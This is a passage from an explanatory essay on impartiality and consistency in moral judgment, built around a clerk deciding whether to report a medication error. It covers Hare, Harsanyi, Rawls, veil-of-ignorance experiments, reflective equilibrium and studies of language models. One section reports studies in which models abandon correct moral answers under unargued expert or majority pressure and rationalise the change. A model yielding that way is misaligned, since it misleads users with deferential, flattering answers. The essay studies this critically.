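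The fourth step belongs to Hare's later work, and it makes the procedure utilitarian. Without it, he had trouble answering fanatics. A sufficiently committed Nazi might sincerely want to die if he turned out to be Jewish, so he could imagine being his victims and still accept his judgment. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare conceded that the argument would not change such a man's mind. With the fourth step, the Nazi's preference would have to be stronger than those of all his victims combined for his judgment to stand.

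Kohlberg gave a developmental version of the same idea, in which children's moral reasoning improves partly because they get better at role-taking, or coordinating other people's viewpoints with their own. At the most advanced stage, a person tests a claim by taking everyone's position in turn and checking whether the claim still seems fair, a process Kohlberg called "moral musical chairs".

### Not knowing which position is yours

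The economist John Harsanyi replaced the tour of positions with a single choice under uncertainty. The clerk lists everyone affected and estimates how well each option turns out for each of them. She then supposes that she has an equal chance of being any of these people, and picks the option with the highest expected welfare. For *n* people, she compares the options using this formula:

*value of option a = (1/n) × [u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a)]*

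Here u₁(a) is the first person's welfare under option *a*, and so on. If a self-interested chooser has an equal chance of being each person, her expected welfare is the average welfare of the group, so she reaches a utilitarian result without being benevolent.

Rawls's version withholds more information. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, people behind his "veil of ignorance" do not know their own or anyone else's status, race, gender, abilities or education. They also do not know how likely they are to end up in any particular position. They compare the worst position in each possible arrangement of society and choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as *maximin*. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* describes this as playing safe, since the chooser might end up in the worst position. Rawls thought people would choose equal basic liberties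 first. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged and were attached to positions open to all on fair terms.

The two decision rules disagree about the clerk.

| | Clerk | Patient | Colleague | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reports the error | 0 | 50 | 20 | 23.3 | 0 |
| She stays silent | 10 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

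Averaging favours reporting by 23.3 to 15, but maximin favours silence by 10 to 0 because the clerk without her bonus is the worst-off person in the table.

Rawls would not have concluded this. He was choosing principles for a society's basic institutions, not deciding single cases, and he measured people's positions by goods such as liberties and income. A follower of Rawls would more likely ask what rules hospitals should have about errors, and people who might turn out to be patients would probably want staff to report errors. But the example shows that two people choosing from almost the same impartial standpoint can reach opposite verdicts.

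### What the procedures leave open

One source of the disagreement is people's attitude to risk, because a choice about fairness made from behind a veil of ignorance is also partly a gamble. In *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2008) examine the idea that fair-minded people should choose for society as if from behind such a veil. In a talk on the subject, Kariv breaks these choices down into two simpler kinds: those that put only one's own consumption at risk, and those about sharing with another person when nothing is uncertain. A person's willingness to take risks need not match their generosity.

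Many positions lie between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. A moderately cautious chooser might average the square roots of the welfare figures, which gives low scores more influence. She would still favour reporting, but only by 3.85 to 3.77. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's rule to pessimism and to aversion to risk and ambiguity, which it treats as cognitive biases. That seems unfair to Rawls, who defended maximin for a choice where nobody knows the odds and the worst outcomes are intolerable. Losing a bonus is not intolerable, though, so his defence gives the clerk little reason to use the rule.

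Comparing welfare between people is also difficult, and the two rules rely on different comparisons. In the table, the clerk without her bonus is worse off than a patient in untreated pain. If we suppose instead that she is comfortably off and add 15 to both her figures, the lowest figure is 15 with reporting and 10 with silence, so maximin now favours reporting. Both averages rise by 5, so the gap between them stays the same.

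Averaging depends on how large each person's gain or loss is compared with the others'. If one of the patient's points were worth only a third as much as one of the others', his gain of 40 would shrink to about 13. The clerk and her colleague lose 15 between them, so averaging would favour silence. No instrument measures different people's welfare in a common unit, but Harsanyi argued that people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves with another person's tastes and circumstances. The result depends on how accurately they imagine this, and the clerk with a high pain tolerance got it wrong.

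The procedures also require a list of the people to consider. If the report embarrassed seven colleagues instead of one, and each lost 5 points, the total loss would be 45 against the patient's gain of 40. Under averaging, she should then keep quiet. Many people would say that a man's pain matters more than the embarrassment of any number of colleagues, and Rawls objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) states the objection that gains to some people cannot simply compensate for severe losses to others.

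It is harder to say whether the list should include future patients, newborns or animals. Rawls's choosers know that they will be free and equal moral persons, so it is unclear how their choice could protect a dog. Harsanyi's formula can include the dog, but only if someone has already decided that dogs count. Perspective-taking cannot settle who belongs on the list, because the list has to be complete before the procedure starts.

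Critics of Rawls add that choosing impartially can mean losing information. In Neuman's summary, a chooser who must forget her race may also have to forget what racism does to people. This objection is stronger against Rawls's thick veil of ignorance than against Hare's procedure, which requires the chooser to imagine each position in detail.

### Veil-of-ignorance experiments

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned the veil of ignorance into a short exercise and tested whether it changes people's moral judgments. They ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total.

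One of the dilemmas was the footbridge case, in which pushing one man in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Participants in the veil condition first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want from a purely selfish point of view. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. Participants in the control condition judged only the ordinary version.

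Huang and colleagues used the same method for several other cases. Suttie's *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (2019) describes the hospital and charity cases, and Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) gives the odds for the charities.

| Dilemma | Chance of benefiting from the option that helps more people | Chance of benefiting from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Push one man off a footbridge to save five | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
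| Take one patient off oxygen to save nine | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Program a car to kill its passenger and save nine pedestrians | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Give $200 to cure two people of blindness in India, or one in the United States | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

In all four cases, participants who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the option that helped more people. The charity decision involved real money, because the researchers would pick one participant at random and send $200 to that person's chosen charity.

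The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other positions as well as impartiality, so any of these could have produced the effect. One experiment with 735 participants tried to separate them using the car dilemma. The control group did the exercise with the odds reversed, so that each participant had a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. They did the same kind of calculation and imagined the same people, but the veil group still gave more utilitarian answers afterwards. This is the most useful result for a functional account, because it suggests that *weighing* people equally has an effect beyond that of imagining their positions. The reversed odds could also have pushed the control group towards saving the passenger, which would exaggerate the difference, but Huang and colleagues report that anchoring on the earlier answer does not explain their results.

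*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics, including Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) in *Moral Decision Making*, argued that a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian makes the utilitarian option the selfish one. That is true, but the odds come from giving participants an equal chance of being each of the ten people, which on Harsanyi's view is how self-interest becomes impartial. The objection would be stronger if participants had given their final verdict behind the veil, but they gave it afterwards, about the ordinary case.

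A later pair of studies avoids the problem because the dilemma involves only two patients. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old arrived moments earlier. Whoever gets it will live to 80. In the veil condition, participants imagined a 50% chance of being either patient, so they were comparing 15 more years of life with 55. This made them more likely to favour the younger patient, both in a first study of 414 people and in a replication with 1,276. The effect was largest among older participants, who went from opposing this choice to supporting it.

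Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that such findings support consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. But their participants were given equal odds of being each person affected and told to be selfish. This is almost exactly Harsanyi's procedure, which is designed to produce utilitarian answers. The dilemmas also don't test utilitarianism against Rawls's maximin rule. In the footbridge dilemma, somebody dies either way, so the worst outcome is the same. In the ventilator dilemma, dying at 25 is arguably the worst outcome, so maximin also favours the younger patient.

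People behind a veil of ignorance have given different answers in studies with different questions. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes an experiment, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, in which people harvested from fields of very unequal quality with help from an AI system. They chose whether the system should help the worst-off or maximise the total harvest. People who did not yet know their own field more often preferred helping the worst-off. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes a study in which people behind the veil instead tended to prefer inequality that favoured those at the top. When they learned their positions, those at the bottom wanted more equality.

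Bruno and colleagues made the comparison more directly by offering 239 Italian participants a maximin option alongside the utilitarian and non-utilitarian ones. They used two veils, a "thick" one modelled on Rawls and a "thin" one modelled on Harsanyi. They report that the veil affected people's judgments, but that the effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received information. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that a dominant preference behind the veil could be evidence for a moral view if the veil is effective and robust. The veil seems to influence people, but the results so far are too mixed to call it robust.

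### Changing the narrator for a language model

A judge who weighs everybody's position fairly should give the same verdict whether the story is told using "I" or "she". In March 2026, van Nuenen and Sachdeva reported testing this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four large language models assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or declined to give a verdict.

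The researchers then used a fifth model to rewrite each story without changing the underlying conflict. Surface edits changed a trivial detail, added an irrelevant sentence or removed one. Viewpoint edits retold the story either in a plainer first person or in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories, some with other types of edit, and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed, and how often each model gave different verdicts on the same unaltered story.

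| Model | Surface edits | Viewpoint edits | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Surface edits changed about as many verdicts as repeating the question would have. Viewpoint edits changed roughly three times as many, and tended to shift verdicts from blaming one party to blaming both or neither.

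The experiment doesn't quite show that the models side with whoever is speaking, because both viewpoint edits also removed the forum's slang and its standard closing question. The version that stayed in the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. So the switch from "I" to "the main person" seems to add only about six points, and much of the rest may come from the loss of the forum's style. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, without editing the story, changed 22.8%.

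Work by Cheng and colleagues, cited by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, gives better evidence that models side with the speaker. When models received opposing accounts of the same kind of dispute, they affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. They seem to give too little weight to the absent party's position in each account. All four models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study now have successors, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems, but other consistency tests can use the same method.

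### Playing a persona

Researchers can also assign a model a perspective. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, instructed 15 models to play 100 different characters. Each model, in each role, answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times. The questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and respondents rate each item from 0 to 5. Costa and colleagues calculated two numbers for each model:

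- *susceptibility* = the standard deviation of the average ratings across personas, averaged over questions
- *robustness* = 1 ÷ the average standard deviation when the same persona answers the same question repeatedly

Susceptibility was fairly similar across models. The most susceptible, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 1.04, only 1.6 times the lowest score. Its ratings typically varied by about one point between characters. Robustness differed far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, so its repeated answers varied by roughly a hundredth of a point, while the least robust models scored about 3.3, so their answers varied by roughly a third of a point.

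So models can change their stated moral views to suit a character, and some can keep the character consistent. This is closest to predicting, and perhaps to imagining, another person's view. The benchmark doesn't show that the predictions are right, because it measures how far a model's ratings move, not whether real people of that description would give the same ratings. Neuman distinguishes copying a group's vocabulary, matching its average survey answers, and reproducing its trade-offs and internal disagreements. He thinks only the last would make a persona a serious simulation of how someone in that position reasons. Even a model that could simulate the clerk, the patient and the colleague perfectly would still need a way to determine how much weight to give each of them.

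### The "view from everywhere"

In October 2026 Neuman proposed that a language model's default judgments, given without any persona, might already reflect some of this weighing. He suggests that a model might approach impartiality by accumulating identities, rather than removing them as Rawls did, since it learns from the writing of rich and poor people, employers and workers, and is none of them. He calls the result a "view from everywhere" and presents it as a hypothesis about how models behave, not a claim that their verdicts are correct.

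He also sets out less flattering explanations for a model that sounds impartial. It might be averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating the outlook of the educated, English-language institutions that produce so much of that text. Or later training might have rewarded the vocabulary of fairness and inclusion. A recommendation to help the poor could come from any of these, so Neuman wants tests that look at how decisions change:

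- Give the model no identity, then a particular one, then a veil, with different versions of the odds behind the veil.
- Describe invented groups, such as "Orins" and "Belans", by their size, income and health, and see whether familiar labels alter the decision.
- Make a historically dominant group the worst-off one, and see whether the model protects whoever is actually worst off.
- Compare a base model with its later versions, to find out which stage of training produced the pattern.

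Neuman acknowledges that training text is not an equal sample of humanity, because wealthy, literate people produce more of it. A model could therefore represent thousands of perspectives and still weigh them very unequally, which is a serious difficulty for the hypothesis. The second and third tests would help detect unequal weighting, because they hold people's circumstances fixed while changing the labels, or reverse the usual link between circumstances and labels.

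The clerk's case would suit the veil condition because the decision rules give different answers to it. A model that gives equal weight to everyone's gains and losses should favour reporting when it has a one in three chance of being each person. A model that gives priority to the worst-off should favour silence with the original figures, but switch to reporting when both of the clerk's figures rise by 15.

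## Recognising contradiction and revising moral beliefs

The clerk can reach a verdict on her own case by comparing the three positions, but that verdict also has to fit her long-held belief that other people should report errors. If she decides that she may keep quiet, her beliefs don't seem to fit together, however carefully she weighed everyone's welfare.

### Treating like cases differently

"Other people should report errors" and "I may stay silent about this one" could both be true, just as one patient should avoid penicillin while another may take it. The clerk contradicts herself only if she also believes that the two cases don't differ in any morally relevant way, and that cases without such a difference should be judged the same way.

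The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe the fault as *practical* inconsistency. Paulo (2019) explains in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* that two responses to similar cases are inconsistent in their sense if they would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were the same case. The responses can be emotions or motives as well as beliefs. Nobody can both report an error and hide it, so the clerk's anger at a silent colleague is inconsistent with her ease about her own silence, even if she never puts either into words.

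Campbell and Kumar's main example is a true story from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The mother reluctantly concluded that they should hand him over to the Nazis, who would murder the whole family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She could find no relevant difference between the two young men, and she changed her mind.

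Paulo sets out the process in five steps. It relies on a common distinction in psychology between System 1, which is fast and emotional, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The clerk might go through it like this:

1. She pictures a colleague who hid a similar error to keep his bonus, and System 1 condemns him. She pictures her own silence, and it seems fine.
2. Using System 2, she notices that the cases are alike and her responses aren't. She looks for a difference and thinks of her lost bonus, but he had a bonus to lose too.
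3. With no difference that seems to matter, she feels the inconsistency as discomfort and wants to get rid of it.
4. She either gives up the less tenable response or suggests a new difference, such as her debts.
5. If she has suggested a new difference, she tests it on a new case, in which the colleague is also in debt, and starts again.

Peter Singer argues that common moral beliefs about famine relief are inconsistent. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins their clothes, but that they may buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child far away. When a critic objects that many other people could help the distant child, Singer replies that we would still have to save the drowning child if other people were standing by the pond doing nothing.

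The procedure doesn't determine which response to give up. Baalsrud's hostess could have decided that the Oslo family should surrender Marius, and the clerk could decide that her colleague did nothing wrong. The procedure also relies on people's intuitions about which differences matter. Paulo points out that the family thought of Baalsrud as a fellow Norwegian, and that the comparison might have failed if they had seen him as an outsider.

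For a functional account, the capacity to recognise contradictions and revise beliefs matters because it connects verdicts to one another. Suppose a system condemned the colleague and excused the clerk. If it showed no tendency to change either verdict or look for a difference between the cases when someone pointed out the conflict, its verdicts would be more like reflexes than judgments.

### Reflective equilibrium

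The clerk can compare two cases without stating a principle, but reflective equilibrium also uses principles. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. A person starts with judgments about cases and looks for principles that would explain them. If a plausible principle conflicts with a judgment, the person can revise either one, and continues until the principles and judgments agree.

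Rawls admitted only *considered* judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists his conditions: the judge should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. The clerk's opinion that she may stay silent fails the last condition, so Rawls's version would exclude it from the process. Critics object to some of this filtering. Rawls also excludes judgments that people hold without confidence, which could remove a far-right extremist's faint sympathy for equality before it could influence anything else.

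*Narrow* equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgments with only minor corrections. Rawls preferred *wide* equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from psychology and other fields. For example, if she learns that people tend to excuse themselves too easily, she has a reason to distrust her judgment of her own conduct. Singer objects that a method with room for every argument is nearly empty. T. M. Scanlon grants most of this, but replies that the method still rules out treating any class of judgments as immune to revision in advance.

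### A formal model with a small example

Descriptions of the method tend to be vague about when a principle fits well enough, or how much a person may change her mind. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, wrote rules exact enough for a computer. Their model has a fixed pool of sentences with known logical relations. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, which may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores the combination on three measures:

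- *account*: how closely the theory's implications match her commitments
- *systematicity*: how much the theory implies, given how few principles it has
- *faithfulness*: how far she has kept her starting commitments

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

*Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness*

The person picks the theory that gives the highest Z for her current commitments. She then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until nothing changes. No step can lower Z, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops.

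Suppose the clerk starts with three commitments: her colleague should report an error, the pharmacist should report one, and she herself may stay silent. The formulas here are cruder than Beisbart and colleagues' own, to keep the arithmetic easy. Account is the share of her commitments that the theory implies, systematicity is 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness is the share of her starting commitments that she keeps. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, as in Beisbart and colleagues' examples.

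| Theory and what she does with it | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone should report", but she still excuses herself | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "Everyone should report", herself included | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| "Others should report" and "I may stay silent" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "Nobody has to report at a cost to herself" | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

The best theory for her starting commitments is "everyone should report", because it covers two of the three with one principle. Once she has adopted it, she does better if she stops excusing herself, because the change adds 0.12 for account and subtracts only 0.03 for faithfulness.

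With different weights, she would keep the bonus. If systematicity counts for only 0.10 and the other two measures for 0.45 each, the theory with a special principle for herself scores 0.95, compared with 0.85 for reporting. Her beliefs would then be consistent. Hare would reject "I may stay silent" as a principle because it isn't universal, but Beisbart and colleagues deliberately let any sentence in the pool serve as a principle.

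They ran their program 500 times from random starting commitments, and it ended at the highest possible score in 95% of runs, or 88% when they varied the weights instead. In one example with evenly balanced starting commitments, two opposed end states tied for the best score, and chance determined which one the program reached. Two careful people could therefore start with the same commitments and end up disagreeing. Agreement looks even harder for a whole community. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used another model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found that groups had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria, although every member was guaranteed to reach one individually.

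The basic version of the 2021 model treats all commitments as equally firm, which is its least realistic feature. Most people are more certain that torture is wrong than that pharmacists should fill in error reports. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add such differences but left them out for simplicity.

### How people revise

A single counterexample can make people less confident in a moral principle. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, describe a 2015 experiment by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel. Participants tended to agree strongly that in life-or-death situations one should always do whatever saves the most lives. They became less confident in this principle after reading about one person who is killed so that his organs can save five patients.

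Moral dumbfounding seems to show the opposite, since Haidt's participants kept condemning the incestuous siblings after the interviewer had dealt with each of their reasons. Kumar and May reply that the participants may have had a good reason, that incest is wrong, but thought the interviewer wanted them to justify that rule, which even philosophers find hard to do. Some may have kept a religious justification to themselves. Kumar and May also note that people don't have this trouble explaining what is wrong with assault or with taking more than a fair share.

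These replies show that the participants could have been reasoning, but not that they would have changed their minds if the reasoning had failed. There is better evidence on that point in a study by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene, where participants tended to find sex between adult siblings more acceptable after reading an evolutionary argument against trusting our automatic aversion to incest.

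Choice blindness is more troubling because it suggests that people can miss a contradiction with what they said a few minutes ago. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper survey of moral opinions, used a conjuring trick to reverse two of the statements after participants had rated them, and then asked participants to explain their answers. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had marked. Some of them probably had no settled opinion, so there was little for the new position to contradict. In that case the survey had recorded a passing answer, as may many other studies that ask people for a moral verdict.

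The order in which people consider cases also affects their moral judgments. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman paired "Push" dilemmas, which resemble the footbridge case, with "Switch" dilemmas, in which one person dies as a side effect of saving five. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, report that participants who read Push first rated Switch about half a point worse than those who read Switch first. Professional philosophers showed order effects too. A 2015 follow-up found that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced these effects.

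Kumar and May think this effect may reflect consistency reasoning rather than bias. On their account, someone who has just said that pushing a man to his death is wrong sees no relevant difference in the next case and condemns that too. Rehren and Blunden object that there are several competing explanations, that trolley cases are a poor guide to everyday morality, and that the half-point shift is less than a tenth of the scale. The consistency explanation also fits one order better than the other. People who read Switch first had seen the same two cases by the end, but they were *less* likely to rate them alike. Perhaps they would have changed their first answer if anyone had asked them to reconsider it.

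Many small revisions might add up to larger changes over time. Rehren and Blunden say nobody knows whether this happens, because no study has followed the same people to see how often they reason about moral questions and whether the effects last. Research on meat-eating comes closest. Students who studied an argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks than students who studied an argument for giving to charity, and a second study replicated the result. But this research measured purchases, and the students could have bought different meals without changing their moral beliefs.

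### Reasons and mere pressure in language models

When a judge revises her verdicts, she should do so for reasons, not because she gives in to pressure. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to distinguish the two in nine language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS benchmark, each with two possible answers. After recording a model's first answer, they asked again, this time claiming, without giving any argument, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer.

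When nudged, a model may correct a wrong answer or abandon a correct one, as judged by the benchmark's labels. Kim and Flanigan divide the rate of corrections by the rate at which models abandon correct answers, so a ratio above 1 means that helpful nudges work better than misleading ones. The table gives the average rates under strongly worded nudges.

| Questions and instructions | Abandons a correct answer | Corrects a wrong answer |
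|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Moral, told to reason before answering | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Moral, told to judge independently of consensus | 16.3% | 17.2% |

The models' ratios averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models are "direction-blind" about morality, meaning they yield to pressure as readily when it makes their answers worse as when it improves them. Instructions changed how often the models gave in, but not the balance between good and bad changes.

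This conclusion has a serious problem, because the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time before any nudge, which is about chance. In both columns, the nudge opposes the model's first answer, and only the label determines whether a change counts as good or bad. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the two rates should be equal however it responds to pressure. The low score is odd, since the models in the 14-model study did distinguish acceptable from unacceptable scenarios in the same benchmark. Turning the items into a choice between A and B may have made them harder to interpret. The contrast with factual questions is also inconsistent, because three of the nine models had factual ratios below 1.

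The finding about confident answers is more informative. When a model had given its first answer a probability above 90%, misleading nudges still changed 41.2% of moral answers, compared with 19.3% of factual ones. These figures cover seven of the models, because the other two did not provide probabilities. Deferring to others is sometimes reasonable, since expert or majority opinion can be evidence. But if the clerk gave up four in ten of her confident moral opinions because somebody mentioned that experts disagreed, we would doubt that she had really held them.

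Kim and Flanigan also read 500 pieces of reasoning from cases in which a model gave in to a misleading nudge. On moral questions, they judged that the nudge had distorted the reasoning in 81.6% of cases. In another 16%, the model reasoned to the labelled answer but then gave the nudged one. The distorted reasoning looks like the rationalising that Haidt attributes to people, though the classification again depends on the labels being correct. All nine models are well behind current ones, which may respond differently.

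### Changing the case

Researchers can also test consistency by changing the case without applying pressure. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with "your family". Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that followed rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

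In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, the family version also shifted people's answers by 12.2 points, the vivid version by 10.5 and the stated benefit by 8.3. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to the stated benefit.

Different verdicts on two cases are inconsistent only if the cases don't differ in a morally relevant way. Many philosophers think people have special duties to their families, so a judge who treats relatives and strangers differently may be applying a principle. A change of verdict is harder to defend when the new version only states a benefit that was already implied, so the models' pattern seems somewhat worse than the human one, unless the added phrase gave them new information. The clearest cases of inconsistency involve edits that nobody would call morally relevant, such as retelling a story from another viewpoint, which changed about a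 quarter of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study.

None of these experiments compares a model's verdicts with principles the model has stated. To do that, researchers could ask a model when people must report errors, and then give it a series of cases in separate conversations. If its answer is that what a person stands to lose by reporting is irrelevant, it should condemn the clerk equally for not reporting an error to protect a bonus of £100 or £5,000. If it doesn't, they could show it both verdicts alongside its principle and see which it revises. They would also need a control in which they falsely told the model that its verdicts conflicted, because a model that apologised and revised in both conditions would only be deferring to the researchers.

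### The coherent Caligula

A judge could pass every test of this kind and still be appalling. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose only basic aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is well informed and reasons flawlessly. He need not make an exception for himself either, if he accepts that anyone like him should do the same. His views are consistent, so no one can change his mind by pointing out a contradiction.

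The scoring in the clerk's example has the same weakness. Suppose another clerk starts out believing that she, her colleague and the pharmacist may all stay silent. The principle "nobody has to report at a cost to herself" fits all her commitments and requires no changes, so she would score a perfect 1.00, higher than the 0.97 scored by the clerk who had to give up her excuse and report the error.

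Christine Korsgaard, whose Kantian view Gibbard was criticising, would deny that Caligula is coherent. She argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and so must value humanity in other people. The weak point is the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Caligula can value his own capacity to choose, perhaps because it helps him torture people effectively, and deny without contradiction that anyone else's matters.

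Sharon Street accepts the conclusion that Korsgaard resists, that a fully coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. On her view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. She stresses how unlike a human being such a Caligula would be. Actual cruel people usually love somebody, resent their own injuries and care what others think of them, so an argument from consistency can appeal to values they already hold. This makes the case less alarming in practice, but Street is still committed to saying that a coherent Caligula makes no mistake.

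Defenders of reflective equilibrium face a similar example, a person who is certain that killing at random is morally required. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this person resembles a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose findings are unreasonable even though she seems to follow scientific procedure. Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that he is justified in holding the result. Both replies are sensible, but they require grounds other than incoherence for criticising someone's starting judgments.

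The four-capacity account can explain why Caligula's verdicts wouldn't have the role of moral judgments. He represents suffering in detail but counts it as a reason in favour of an act, so he fails at the same step as the torturer. That failure doesn't show that he is mistaken about what to do.

Consistency can still lead people to apply a firm conviction to a case where they had not applied it before. Kumar and May describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation known for picketing soldiers' funerals with hateful signs. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter asked patient questions that brought out inconsistencies in her beliefs. They could do this because some of her beliefs already conflicted with the church's teaching, whereas Caligula would have no conflicting beliefs for his friends to point out.

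## Resisting narrow self-interest

A clerk can believe, without contradiction, that nobody has to report an error when doing so would harm their own interests. If something is wrong with her view, it is that she gives her own interests too much weight. This could mean that she lacks *concern*, which is giving other people's welfare some weight; *even-handedness*, which is reaching the same verdict she would reach if somebody else stood to gain; or *resolve*, which is acting on her verdict even when doing so harms her interests.

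Self-interest can distort a person's judgment or weaken his resolve to act on it, and either can happen without the other. A councillor may care about his town and still overrate the bid from a builder who has promised him a job. A driver may know that he ought to leave a note on the car he has scratched, and drive off anyway. The councillor's judgment has gone wrong, but the driver's seems fine, so it isn't obvious that resolve is part of the role of a moral *judgment*.

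### How much weight other people get

Concern is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose the clerk gives her own welfare a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of *a*:

*value of an option = her own welfare + a × (the sum of everyone else's welfare)*

With the figures from her case, reporting is worth 70*a* and silence is worth 10 + 35*a*. Silence is worth more only if 10 exceeds 35*a*, so *a* must be below about 0.29. She can care about herself three times as much as about a stranger and still report the error.

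If *a* is 0, she is an egoist, and if it is 1, she ranks the options by their average across persons. The formula doesn't determine which value is right, and most people think some preference for oneself is acceptable. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If she stood to lose 40 points instead of 10 by reporting, perhaps because she would lose her job, silence would rank higher even if she counted everyone equally. Resisting narrow self-interest therefore can't mean always deciding against oneself.

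Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, build a richer version out of two levels. At level 0, a person's utility (U₀) is just her own welfare. At level 1, it includes other people's level-0 utilities, so that what is good for them becomes partly good from her point of view:

*U₁(clerk) = (1 − γ) × U₀(clerk) + γ × [α₁ × U₀(patient) + α₂ × U₀(colleague)]*

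Here γ is how much she cares about others in general, from 0 to 1, and each α is how much she cares about one person in particular. If both αs are 1, she reports whenever γ is above about 0.22, which is the same threshold as before in different units.

The model derives α from her relationship to each person, so she doesn't need to learn a new one for everyone she meets. The model has six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people who have cooperated with her) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). She gives each principle a weight, and a person's α is mainly the sum of the weights that apply to them. Suppose she puts 0.5 on herself and 0.1 on each of the others. The patient is a stranger, so he gets 0.1. The colleague is a friend on the same staff and in the same cooperative community, so he gets 0.4.

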